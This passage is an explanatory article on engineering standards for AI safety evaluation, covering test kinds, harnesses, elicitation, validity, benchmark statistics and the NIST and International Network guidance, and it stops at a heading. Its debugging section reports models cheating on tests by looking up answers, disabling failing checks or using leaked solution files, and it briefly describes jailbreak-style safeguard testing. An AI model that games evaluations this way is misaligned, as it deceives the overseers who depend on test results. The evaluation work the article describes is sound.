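# Engineering standards and reference protocols for AI safety evaluation

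## What a standard for AI safety evaluation specifies

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test that produces evidence about the harm an AI model or product could cause. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside firms also run them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results. An evaluation standard is a published, shared specification of how to design, run, report or judge such a test.

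### The tests and their vocabulary

Safety evaluations come in three kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the model's protections hold, such as whether a tester posing as a chemistry teacher can persuade it to explain a nerve agent after it has refused. A propensity evaluation measures how the model tends to behave, such as how often it agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

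A good result in one kind of evaluation can't replace a result in another. A model that knows a great deal about pathogens may still be hard to misuse because its safeguards work, while a model with weak safeguards may lack dangerous capabilities. Researchers also classify evaluations differently. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on testing chatbots with real users in mind, counts jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get around a model's refusals) among the techniques of capability evaluation. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, treats adversarial probing as a separate activity with its own methods.

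Most tests look only at behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) accepts that tests could in principle examine a model's internal workings, but argues that researchers do not yet understand them well enough to judge safety from them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on many models. One example is a set of two hundred multiple-choice questions on virology, scored by the share answered correctly. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how far two groups of people get on the same task, one with AI help and the other with only an internet search.

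The harness is the software around the model during a test. It supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and budget, and it does the scoring. In a hacking test, the harness might give the model a command line, let it take fifty steps and then check whether it has found a hidden password. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance before measuring it, for example by rewording an instruction that the model keeps misreading. Testers who skip elicitation may report that a model lacks an ability it has. The International Network warns that testers can also tune their prompts so closely to particular questions that the score no longer holds for others.

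Two further terms concern what a score means. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A questionnaire that asks a model what it would do with access to a company's bank account measures only the model's answers, so the tester still has to show that those answers predict what it would do. A result has external validity if it holds outside the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one short message may comply when the request comes in the fortieth message of a long conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a difficulty peculiar to AI: models increasingly recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

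Specialists do not agree on what "evaluation" means. The International Network uses it for a set of tasks, but acknowledges that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "evaluation" as the broader term and treats testing as one method of it. The plan also takes the terms "verification" and "validation" from quality management. Verification checks a system against its written specification, and validation checks it against its intended use. A chatbot that meets its specification can still fail validation if the specification did not account for the teenagers who will use it.

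### Who writes standards, and how widely they apply

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) formally defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This narrow definition comes from a guide by ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. Most of what AI evaluators call standards would not meet it, because evaluators work largely from agency guidelines, drafts and the published protocols of individual testers. NIST regards guidelines and technical reports as quicker to produce than standards, less prescriptive, and usually based on less consensus, though they can later become the basis of a standard. The looser usage does no harm as long as readers know which kind of document they are reading.

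Five names recur in this work:

- **SC 42** is the subcommittee through which ISO and IEC jointly write AI standards.
- **CEN-CENELEC** is the pair of European standards organisations that write standards in support of EU law, including the AI Act.
- **NIST** develops measurement methods and guidelines, and contributes drafts to the international committees.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models with US developers.
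- **The AI safety and security institutes** are government bodies that test advanced models.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers. The European Commission's AI Office does some of the same testing but is also a regulator. These bodies meet in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which formed in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the EU. In December 2025 the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. They also made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members finished their first guidance document in July 2026.

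Standards can also be horizontal, applying across many sectors, or vertical, applying to a single sector such as health care or transport. For safety evaluation, it helps to extend "vertical" to cover a single risk, such as biological misuse, because tests for the same risk at different companies have more in common than tests for different risks at the same company. SC 42 works mostly on horizontal standards, and mostly on concepts and governance. By NIST's count, in June 2024 only 3 of its 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress dealt with measurement.

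Horizontal work on testing has stayed general on purpose. In its 2025 outline, NIST ruled out detailed prescriptions on method because the field was changing too quickly. Its newer draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage process for building their own assessments "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Such a framework can improve a tester's planning, but two testers who follow it could still choose different tests of hacking ability. They need a vertical standard to specify which test to run.

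### Five kinds of standard

A claim that a model or its maker "meets the standard" means little unless one knows what the standard covers. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide, includes standards for shared vocabularies and for interfaces between products, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, groups AI standards into four practical categories. Five kinds of standard bear directly on safety evaluation, and each has a different purpose.

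Auditors use a *management-system standard* to assess whether an organisation handles its risks in an orderly way. The leading example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. An auditor who applies it looks at roles, risk processes and reviews. Because the certificate concerns the organisation, it can be accurate even if the company releases a model that helps people build weapons.

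A *test-method standard* specifies how to measure something so that different testers would measure it the same way. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in 2025, is a general example. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, lists test processes, documentation and types of test, ranging from checks on data quality to checks on a model's robustness. NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the International Network's guide serve a similar purpose for language-model benchmarks but lack the formal status. The Network's guide covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and excludes safeguard tests, propensity tests and uplift studies.

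A *performance requirement* sets the level of performance that counts as good enough. The AI Standards Hub puts test methods and performance requirements in one class, and its example, the accuracy at which a medical device counts as safe to use, needs both. They are still worth separating, since people can agree on how to measure something and disagree about the level they will accept. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) puts requirements in one layer and the procedures for checking compliance in the next. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues from a legal perspective that a rule demanding "robustness" stays a general principle until someone attaches test suites and acceptance criteria to it. An acceptance criterion defines which results count as safe enough for a given decision.

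A *reporting standard* specifies what a tester must disclose for an outsider to judge the result. A reader can learn very little from a score of 40 per cent without knowing the number of attempts, the version of the model and the margin of error. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute says that informed decisions and meaningful oversight require good reporting.

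Finally, a *competence standard for testers* specifies what makes a tester fit to do the work. ISO/IEC 42006, which OIML's *International Standards on AI* lists, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which can be confused with requirements for testers. It covers the competence of someone who inspects a company's risk procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, but not the skills of a team that tries to make a model write malware.

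### Two senses of "gold standard"

People who want better AI evaluation often ask for a gold standard, which in medicine means the best available test. For a sore throat, the gold standard is a culture, in which a laboratory grows bacteria from a swab. This takes a day or more, while a nurse can use a rapid kit that gives an answer in minutes. To find out how far to trust the kit, researchers run both tests on the same patients and compute two figures. Sensitivity is the share of culture-positive patients whom the kit flags, and specificity is the share of culture-negative patients whom it clears. If the culture finds 100 infections and the kit flags 85 of them, the kit's sensitivity is 85 per cent.

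A gold standard is the best available test, but it can still be wrong. The culture misses some infections, and when the kit detects one of these, the comparison counts the kit's correct result as an error. Doctors replace a gold standard when a better test becomes available.

The counterpart in AI is a reference protocol, the agreed best available test for one risk domain, which testers use to check cheaper tests. For biological misuse, the obvious candidate is the uplift study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies as measuring how much a model actually increases a would-be attacker's capabilities. A question set is far cheaper to run. To calibrate it, researchers would need to run both tests on several models and see whether the models that score higher on the questions also give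 people more help. The analogy is weaker here because a throat kit can be checked on thousands of patients, whereas each uplift study adds only one model to the comparison, and newer models may have replaced that one before the next study ends.

The phrase is also used more loosely, as general praise for careful work rather than the name of a test that others must match. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that robust and well-communicated evaluation practices "advance gold-standard science", and two weeks later NIST (2026) called for international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". The draft that NIST was presenting in January covers automated benchmarks, which the agency grants cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. In medical terms,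 the draft is guidance on using the quick test kit well, not on the gold standard.

### One question, followed through

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can help a novice do some dangerous laboratory work. A standard would have to settle several things before two testers could answer that question in the same way.

A standard would first define the construct, the thing to be measured. Suppose the question is whether a model helps a novice do X. The novice could be someone who has never held a pipette or a second-year biology student. "Do X" might mean writing a workable plan, or finishing the task at a bench with a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. "Help" needs a comparison, usually a person with an internet search. A multiple-choice virology test would instead measure the model's own knowledge, which a novice may or may not be able to use.

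A standard must then address the test procedure. Testing with the model's safeguards off shows what the model could contribute to someone who had bypassed them, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary user would get. Testers must also decide how long participants work and whether to train them in writing prompts. Training would be a form of elicitation, but it would also make the novices less representative of novices in general. A horizontal standard can require testers to record and justify these choices, but only a vertical standard can prescribe them.

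A standard also has to specify how to judge the result. Suppose 100 people work with the model and 100 without it, 18 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed, and the government has set a limit of 10 percentage points of uplift. The measured difference is 8 points, but with groups of this size the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 2 points below zero to about 18 above. The model passes if the best estimate is compared with the limit, but fails if the upper end of the interval is used instead. An acceptance criterion has to state the limit, how sure the tester must be that the model stays under it, and which decision the result is meant to support, since a trial with fifty vetted biologists and a public release may deserve different limits.

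Whether anyone else can see this depends on what the report includes. Those figures could be accurately summarised as "no significant uplift" or as "the model may nearly triple a novice's chance of success", because adding 18 percentage points to a 10 per cent success rate gives 28 per cent. A reporting standard would require the counts, the interval, the state of the safeguards and the instructions that participants received.

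A standard also specifies who runs the test, because a developer and a third-party evaluator could run very different tests even if everything else were fixed. The developer knows the model best and can switch off its safeguards, but it also has a product to sell. A third-party evaluator, which is neither the developer nor under its control, has less at stake in the result but may get only the public version of the model and a few days to test it.

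## Why evaluators ask for common standards

Evaluators ask for common standards largely because safety results are hard to compare. A score depends not only on the model but also on the software, settings and scoring rule, which each tester chooses differently. A capability test from September 2026 gives an idea of how much these choices can change a score.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares a model's efficiency with that of people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and published two scores on the same day. Astra's best result was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

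The harnesses ran the same model on the same set of games but handled the model's memory differently. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which it uses for models from every developer, lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

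OpenAI had described the same effect in an older model in July. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

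ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The two headline figures come from different effort settings because each is the best in its column. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter.

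Readers soon lost track of which harness produced which score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including through the outlet's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra had improved a great deal on its predecessor, but the comparison credited the model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

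### The same problem in safety tests

Many safety evaluations are capability tests like ARC-AGI-3, but they test for dangerous capabilities, so a weak harness does more damage. Suppose a model could break into a company's network but fails the test because the harness discards its plan after each step. The tester reports a low score, which counts in favour of release. On a public leaderboard, the same mistake would only move the developer down a few places.

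In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much such choices affect safety benchmark scores. He tested six leading models for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three scaffolds, the parts of a harness that organise a model's work into steps. Over 60,112 scored runs, two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model to work on. When it split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so most of the copies answered an open-ended question instead.

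The format of a question affects the score. In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options, and models scored 4.8 points better on bias and 19.6 points better on sycophancy without them. A program can read off a chosen letter, while free text needs a judge (here another model), so the gap reflects the whole procedure and doesn't mean that the models had become safer. The choice of judge also affects the results. A simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

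The averages also hid models that moved in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same questions. Gringras worked alone and built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so he asks for an independent team to repeat the work. His benchmarks don't cover weapons or hacking, and he leaves it open whether tests for those risks are as sensitive.

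Testers and users may also reach the same model by different routes. Most testers use an API, the interface for programmers, while most people use a chat product that adds its own instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant by both routes. They asked each question six times by each route, three with web search and three without, and collected 4,812 answers.

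With search off, the chat product was 2 to 3 points less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, though the gap on the bias questions was small enough to be chance. Turning search on reversed the order on the other benchmark, SafetyBench, where the API's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 80.6 per cent and the chat product's from 85.9 to 84.4. Depending on the set-up, 6 to 21 per cent of questions got different answers across the three runs. The model declined to answer only six times, on four questions, and it declined three of those questions in only one of the three runs. Six refusals are too few to estimate a rate, but a user can get round an inconsistent refusal by asking again. The audit covers one product in one week, so the gaps may differ in size for other models.

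Results from tests of safeguards are also hard to compare. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get round a model's protections. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on rates that measure different things, or that measure the intended thing badly. Rates can measure different things even if testers differ only in how many attempts they make per request. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries once per request will report about 2 per cent, while one who tries 100 times and counts a success if any attempt works will report about 87 per cent for the same attack on the same model.

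Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, looked for a shared evaluation procedure. They reviewed 373 studies and made an exploratory comparison of the public evidence on ten leading models. They found no protocol that covered several aspects of safety and was applied consistently to all ten. Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, standardise part of the work, but organisations still differ in the attackers they assume, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use. Because the comparison relied on public evidence, it would have missed any common protocol that developers use privately.

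Even if evaluators agreed on procedure, they would still need to examine what the benchmarks measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified 170 of them as testing only known risks with prepared prompts. Of the 210, 166 rely mainly or entirely on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for doing so. Two models could therefore both score 95 per cent on a test even if one's failures were crude jokes and the other's were instructions for making a poison.

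A pass rate also leaves out how often the dangerous request comes up. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that ask for such content

In the paper's example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 95.1 per cent of hateful requests and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones, so it failed about three times as often on sexual requests. In a sample of real chats, however, hateful requests made up 0.14 per cent of queries and sexual requests 5.93 per cent. The formula gives roughly 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hateful content and 900 for sexual content, more than a hundredfold difference. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The correction assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as those in the test. It also doesn't account for severity, so a low exposure figure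 would be poor reassurance about a rare but catastrophic harm.

### Who relies on published benchmarks

People who choose between models seem to know that benchmark scores have limits. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development or policy. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to rank models, but those in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. The interviews covered AI benchmarks in general, not only safety benchmarks.

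For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom then worked in industry. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026. For their own safety decisions, the industry participants relied on internal tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Some participants did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published, and one thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as public relations.

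Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, especially as Li and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts and social media. The participants worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and a team that tests for biological weapons may work differently. Hardy and colleagues' 19 interviews are also a small sample, and they date from September 2024. But if many companies do base their decisions on internal tests, a standard that covers only public benchmarks will leave out the evidence they use.

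### What people want a standard to fix

Calls for common evaluation rules are older than most of these studies. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, summarised public comments on how to check AI systems. NTIA's *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024) quotes the software company Salesforce, which expected standardised definitions and methods to make audits more consistent. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents accounting firms, wanted safety standards that an auditor could check a system against. NTIA considered standards critical but thought that common evaluation methods needed more research.

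Later proposals are more specific, and their aims differ. One aim is agreement on terms. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that has built security evaluations, wrote that the field had not yet agreed on what a good evaluation is. They want testers to start from the decision that the result will inform and from a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. Otherwise a test can measure something other than the ability it is named for. For example, several testers have measured hacking ability with problems from a student security contest, but some of those problems test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze.

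The fullest proposal on procedure came from Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, a US research institute. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can do many kinds of task. The authors wanted the EU to set up a group of independent experts who would write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. The standards would promote external validity and three further aims:

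- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- **Portability:** other institutions can run the test on their own equipment.

To serve these aims, Paskov and colleagues suggest rules on sample sizes and statistical tests, strong elicitation, and software that lets one tester run another's evaluation with little extra work. Ulurmak and Kurban propose a more concrete minimum for safety protocols. A tester should specify which behaviour counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how the judge treats partial answers. The tester should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, and record the exact version and settings of the system. In the 2 per cent attack example, specifying the number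 of attempts would have been enough to explain the two results.

Other requests concern disclosure. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 benchmarks say which risks they leave out, and they recommend that all benchmarks do so. Encarnación and colleagues want safety evaluations to account for how the tester accessed the model, whether search was on and how much the answers varied between runs. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least an outline of their internal safety tests. Disclosure is an easier place to start because testers can meet these requests without first agreeing on a method. However, commenters told NTIA that disclosure can conflict with privacy, security and the protection of intellectual property.

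Gekker and colleagues also want people to agree on thresholds while they are designing a test, because once the results are in, everyone knows which threshold would let the model pass. A threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. In their example, which concerns employees who might attack critical infrastructure from inside, the model crosses the threshold if its code spreads through a network and causes damage in 10 per cent of attempts.

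The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would also approve outside evaluators, periodically review their fitness, and audit their methods and results. Paskov and colleagues modeled the rules for evaluators' conduct on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

### Whether everyone should run the same test

Some results differ because testers are asking different questions, so the need for common standards doesn't mean that all testers should use one test. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and its Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. It now plans to publish both scores, clearly labeled. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products, which is reasonable for predicting what customers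 will get, although those settings also give OpenAI's models higher scores.

A test for misuse may need a harness unlike either of these, because a skilled attacker can build a better one. In another run, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute its own code, and the model built planners and search programs for individual games. An evaluation of the most a model could do for an attacker should allow for such tools, even if they make it harder to compare models fairly. A standard could specify which kind of harness suits which question and require testers to label the result.

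Fixing one set-up for everyone could also hide important differences. In Gringras's sycophancy test, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 shifts by 35.6 points when the tester switches from direct questions to map-reduce. If a standard prescribed either method, testers would get repeatable results that could mislead a company using the other. Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration in which people will use a model. He also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is far too wide to support a release decision.

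Using different benchmarks also gives some protection, because testers who all used the same one would miss the same risks. Yu and colleagues found that only 2 of 210 benchmarks test for risks that nobody has foreseen. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the evaluations in a set overlap, so that a lucky or unlucky result on one can be detected by comparing it with the others. Paskov and colleagues warned that their own proposal could backfire, because rigid standards could discourage new evaluators and new methods, and the mere existence of standards could make people believe that the risks are under control.

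Some disagreements are about values, and better methods will not remove them. Many safety benchmarks depend on people who judge whether an answer is harmful, and Li and colleagues' participants differed on how to interpret disagreement among these raters. One thought a benchmark could be valid only if its ratings were reliable. Another had put clinical experts through training, group discussions and several rounds of rating, because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. A third considered safety subjective, because people in different parts of the world may recognise different stereotypes. She wanted a benchmark to cover the range of views rather than enforce one.

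Both positions can be right about different cases. If raters disagree because the instructions never said whether to count sarcasm, clearer instructions will resolve the disagreement, and a standard can require them. But if raters in two countries still disagree after reading the same clear instructions, a majority vote will produce a single label by discarding the minority's view. Group discussion doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, since people may give way to a confident colleague without changing their minds. Li and colleagues conclude that top-down safety standards are hard to sustain. They favour tests that developers keep revising based on real use, but they still want shared rules on when to update or retire a benchmark.

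Disagreement between raters is less of a problem for a hacking test, where the model either obtains the hidden password or does not. For a benchmark of offensive or distressing content, a standard could specify how many raters to use and where to recruit them, and require the tester to publish how much their judgements varied. A company that sells the product in two countries where raters disagree would still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

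## Running a test: objectives, elicitation, scoring and statistics

Two voluntary documents describe, step by step, how to run an automated test of a language model. NIST released the first, the draft AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the second in July, building on NIST's draft and adding advice for third-party evaluators. The Network still cited AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft, is now called CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

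Both documents cover setting an objective, choosing benchmarks, designing the protocol, elicitation, writing code, running tests and debugging, in that order. NIST's draft also covers analysis and reporting. The Network's guide excludes the interpretation of results, so NIST is the main official source on statistics.

### Objective, construct and benchmark

The Network asks evaluators to state a test's purpose before they develop or run it, because the purpose affects every later choice. For example, a ministry may want to screen a new model to see whether it has enough knowledge of chemistry to need a closer check for misuse. In this screening test, missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. The Network's own example is a company that uses AI to sort job applications and may care most about either never missing a strong candidate or filtering out weak ones.

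The evaluator next defines the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. "Chemistry knowledge" is too vague to test, so the evaluator might define it as the ability to answer graduate-level chemistry questions without internet access. The definition should also list what it excludes, such as laboratory skill, and separate any sub-skills that could confound the result. For example, a model that knows the chemistry may still get a question about reaction yields wrong because of an arithmetic error.

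The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks only after that. One candidate is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, according to Liquid AI's documentation page *GPQA Diamond*. The Network wants evaluators to inspect such questions by hand where possible and to record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is merely related to it, or predicts some later outcome. For the ministry, GPQA Diamond is merely related, since it also covers physics and biology and doesn't directly measure misuse. The evaluator would need evidence from chemists and threat models that high-scoring AI models are the ones worth checking.

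A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the newest models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. If a model was trained on the benchmark's questions, it may score higher than it would on new ones, a problem known as contamination. Keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that NIST does not share. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary and the first phase accepts only a few models and tasks, so NIST cautions against reading too much into early results.

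The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, applied the NIST draft to the question of whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups also signed, reports that the highest-stakes decisions came in this first part, defining what to measure and why. Existing benchmarks were not designed to detect steering, so an evaluator could follow every later step correctly and still miss it.

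### Comparable scores or best performance

The protocol is the full set of procedures for choosing a test's questions, formatting the prompts, querying the model and scoring its answers. The Network takes three principles for designing a protocol from NIST: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the evaluator should weigh thoroughness against cost. Keeping results comparable can conflict with elicitation.

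Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair. A model that works best by reasoning at length first may score badly only because the prompt allows nothing but a single letter as the answer. Rewriting the prompt for that model removes the disadvantage, but it also means giving the models different tests.

The Network resolves this by treating scoring and generation separately. Evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics (written grading schemes) and graders for every model. Generation, which includes the prompt and the model's settings, may vary with the purpose. An evaluator testing how a particular prompt works on different models should keep the prompt constant, while one testing what each model can do should find the conditions that suit each model. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra fit this division.

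This rule is sensible but leaves two gaps. First, when generation varies, a score depends partly on how hard the evaluator tried, so a model that got a week of tuning has an advantage over one that got an afternoon. The Network asks evaluators to document every change they make, why they made it and what effect it had. This record lets readers see unequal effort but doesn't correct for it. Second, using the same grader for every model can still be unfair, because a judge model biased towards long answers gives the wordiest model an advantage. The Network therefore tells evaluators to check graders for bias and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

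### Elicitation and scoring settings

Evaluators try to elicit a model's best performance by testing different instructions, formats and settings, but the version that scores highest may only have been lucky. Suppose 20 equally good prompts each give the model a 60 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If each answer is an independent draw, the best of the 20 will score about 69 per cent on average. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the model's accuracy by about nine points.

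To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- **An exploratory set** of two to five questions, for trying things out by hand and reading the answers.
- **A tuning set**, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **An evaluation set**, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which the evaluator leaves alone until tuning is finished and then uses for the reported score.

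The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that the absolute size of the first two sets usually matters more. A percentage of a small benchmark may contain few questions, as with GPQA Diamond, where thirty per cent is only 59.

Evaluators should also record the settings that affect how a model answers. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Setting it to zero doesn't make the output fully repeatable, because the provider's computers also introduce variation, for example in how they group requests. Another is reasoning effort. Raising it usually improves results but costs more. The same model may also have different capabilities on different providers, for instance if one has compressed it to save memory. The record should state whether the safeguards were on and describe any attempt to get around them.

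Running each question several times reduces the effect of chance, but the evaluator then has to combine the attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 10 attempts. Averaging scores it 40 per cent, a majority vote between right and wrong scores it zero, and pass@10, which counts any success, scores it 100 per cent. The Network asks evaluators to choose the rule that matches the construct. Pass@10 suits an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a right answer, while the average suits someone who asks once.

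### Code, shared tools and debugging

The advice on code follows ordinary software practice. Evaluators should number the versions of a test, so that readers can trace each result to the code that produced it, and build the test from interchangeable parts. They should try a few questions before paying for a full run. They should also keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and any judge model, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact state of the code.

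Shared software does much of this. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sends questions to a model, handles errors and logs the results, and it includes many public benchmarks. An Inspect test has separate components for the questions, the steps the model takes to reach an answer, and the scoring. An evaluator can therefore change the prompt without changing the scorer, as the Network's rule on comparability requires. Singapore's Moonshot serves a similar purpose. The Network's members also looked at a newly released Engineering Playbook when they met in Seoul in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the playbook among its evaluation tools.

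Tests of agents, systems that use tools and act over many steps, are harder to share because they need a working computer environment as well as a question. METR, a US non-profit that tests agents, addressed this with its Task Standard, a common format for packaging a task's instructions, the agent's starting environment and the code that scores the agent's work. A second organisation can then run the task without rebuilding it. The standard does not specify which tasks to run, how large a budget to give the agent or how much effort to put into elicitation. METR's Example Protocol, to which the Network refers its readers, gives advice on running the tests.

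Debugging continues throughout the test, and the Network recommends doing much of it by reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. Some models score well by cheating. They search for the answers online, disable a check that their code fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Others fail because they misread an instruction or refuse without saying so. A model may also remark that it seems to be in a test. The evaluator should report such remarks, but a model may notice the test without mentioning it. If there are too many transcripts to read, a second model can scan them, provided that people check a sample of its findings.

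NFHA's trial supports the advice to read the raw output. Its automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates that staff found when they audited the data by hand. NFHA also ran into the problem that a provider may withdraw a judge model, which stops the evaluation from working. Logs alone won't solve this, and NFHA suggests planning in advance for the judge's replacement.

The Network advises evaluators to check for a badly served model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This check is useful, but it can bias results. Evaluators who look for bugs only when a score falls below the developer's will correct errors that lower scores and leave those that raise them.

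### What the score estimates

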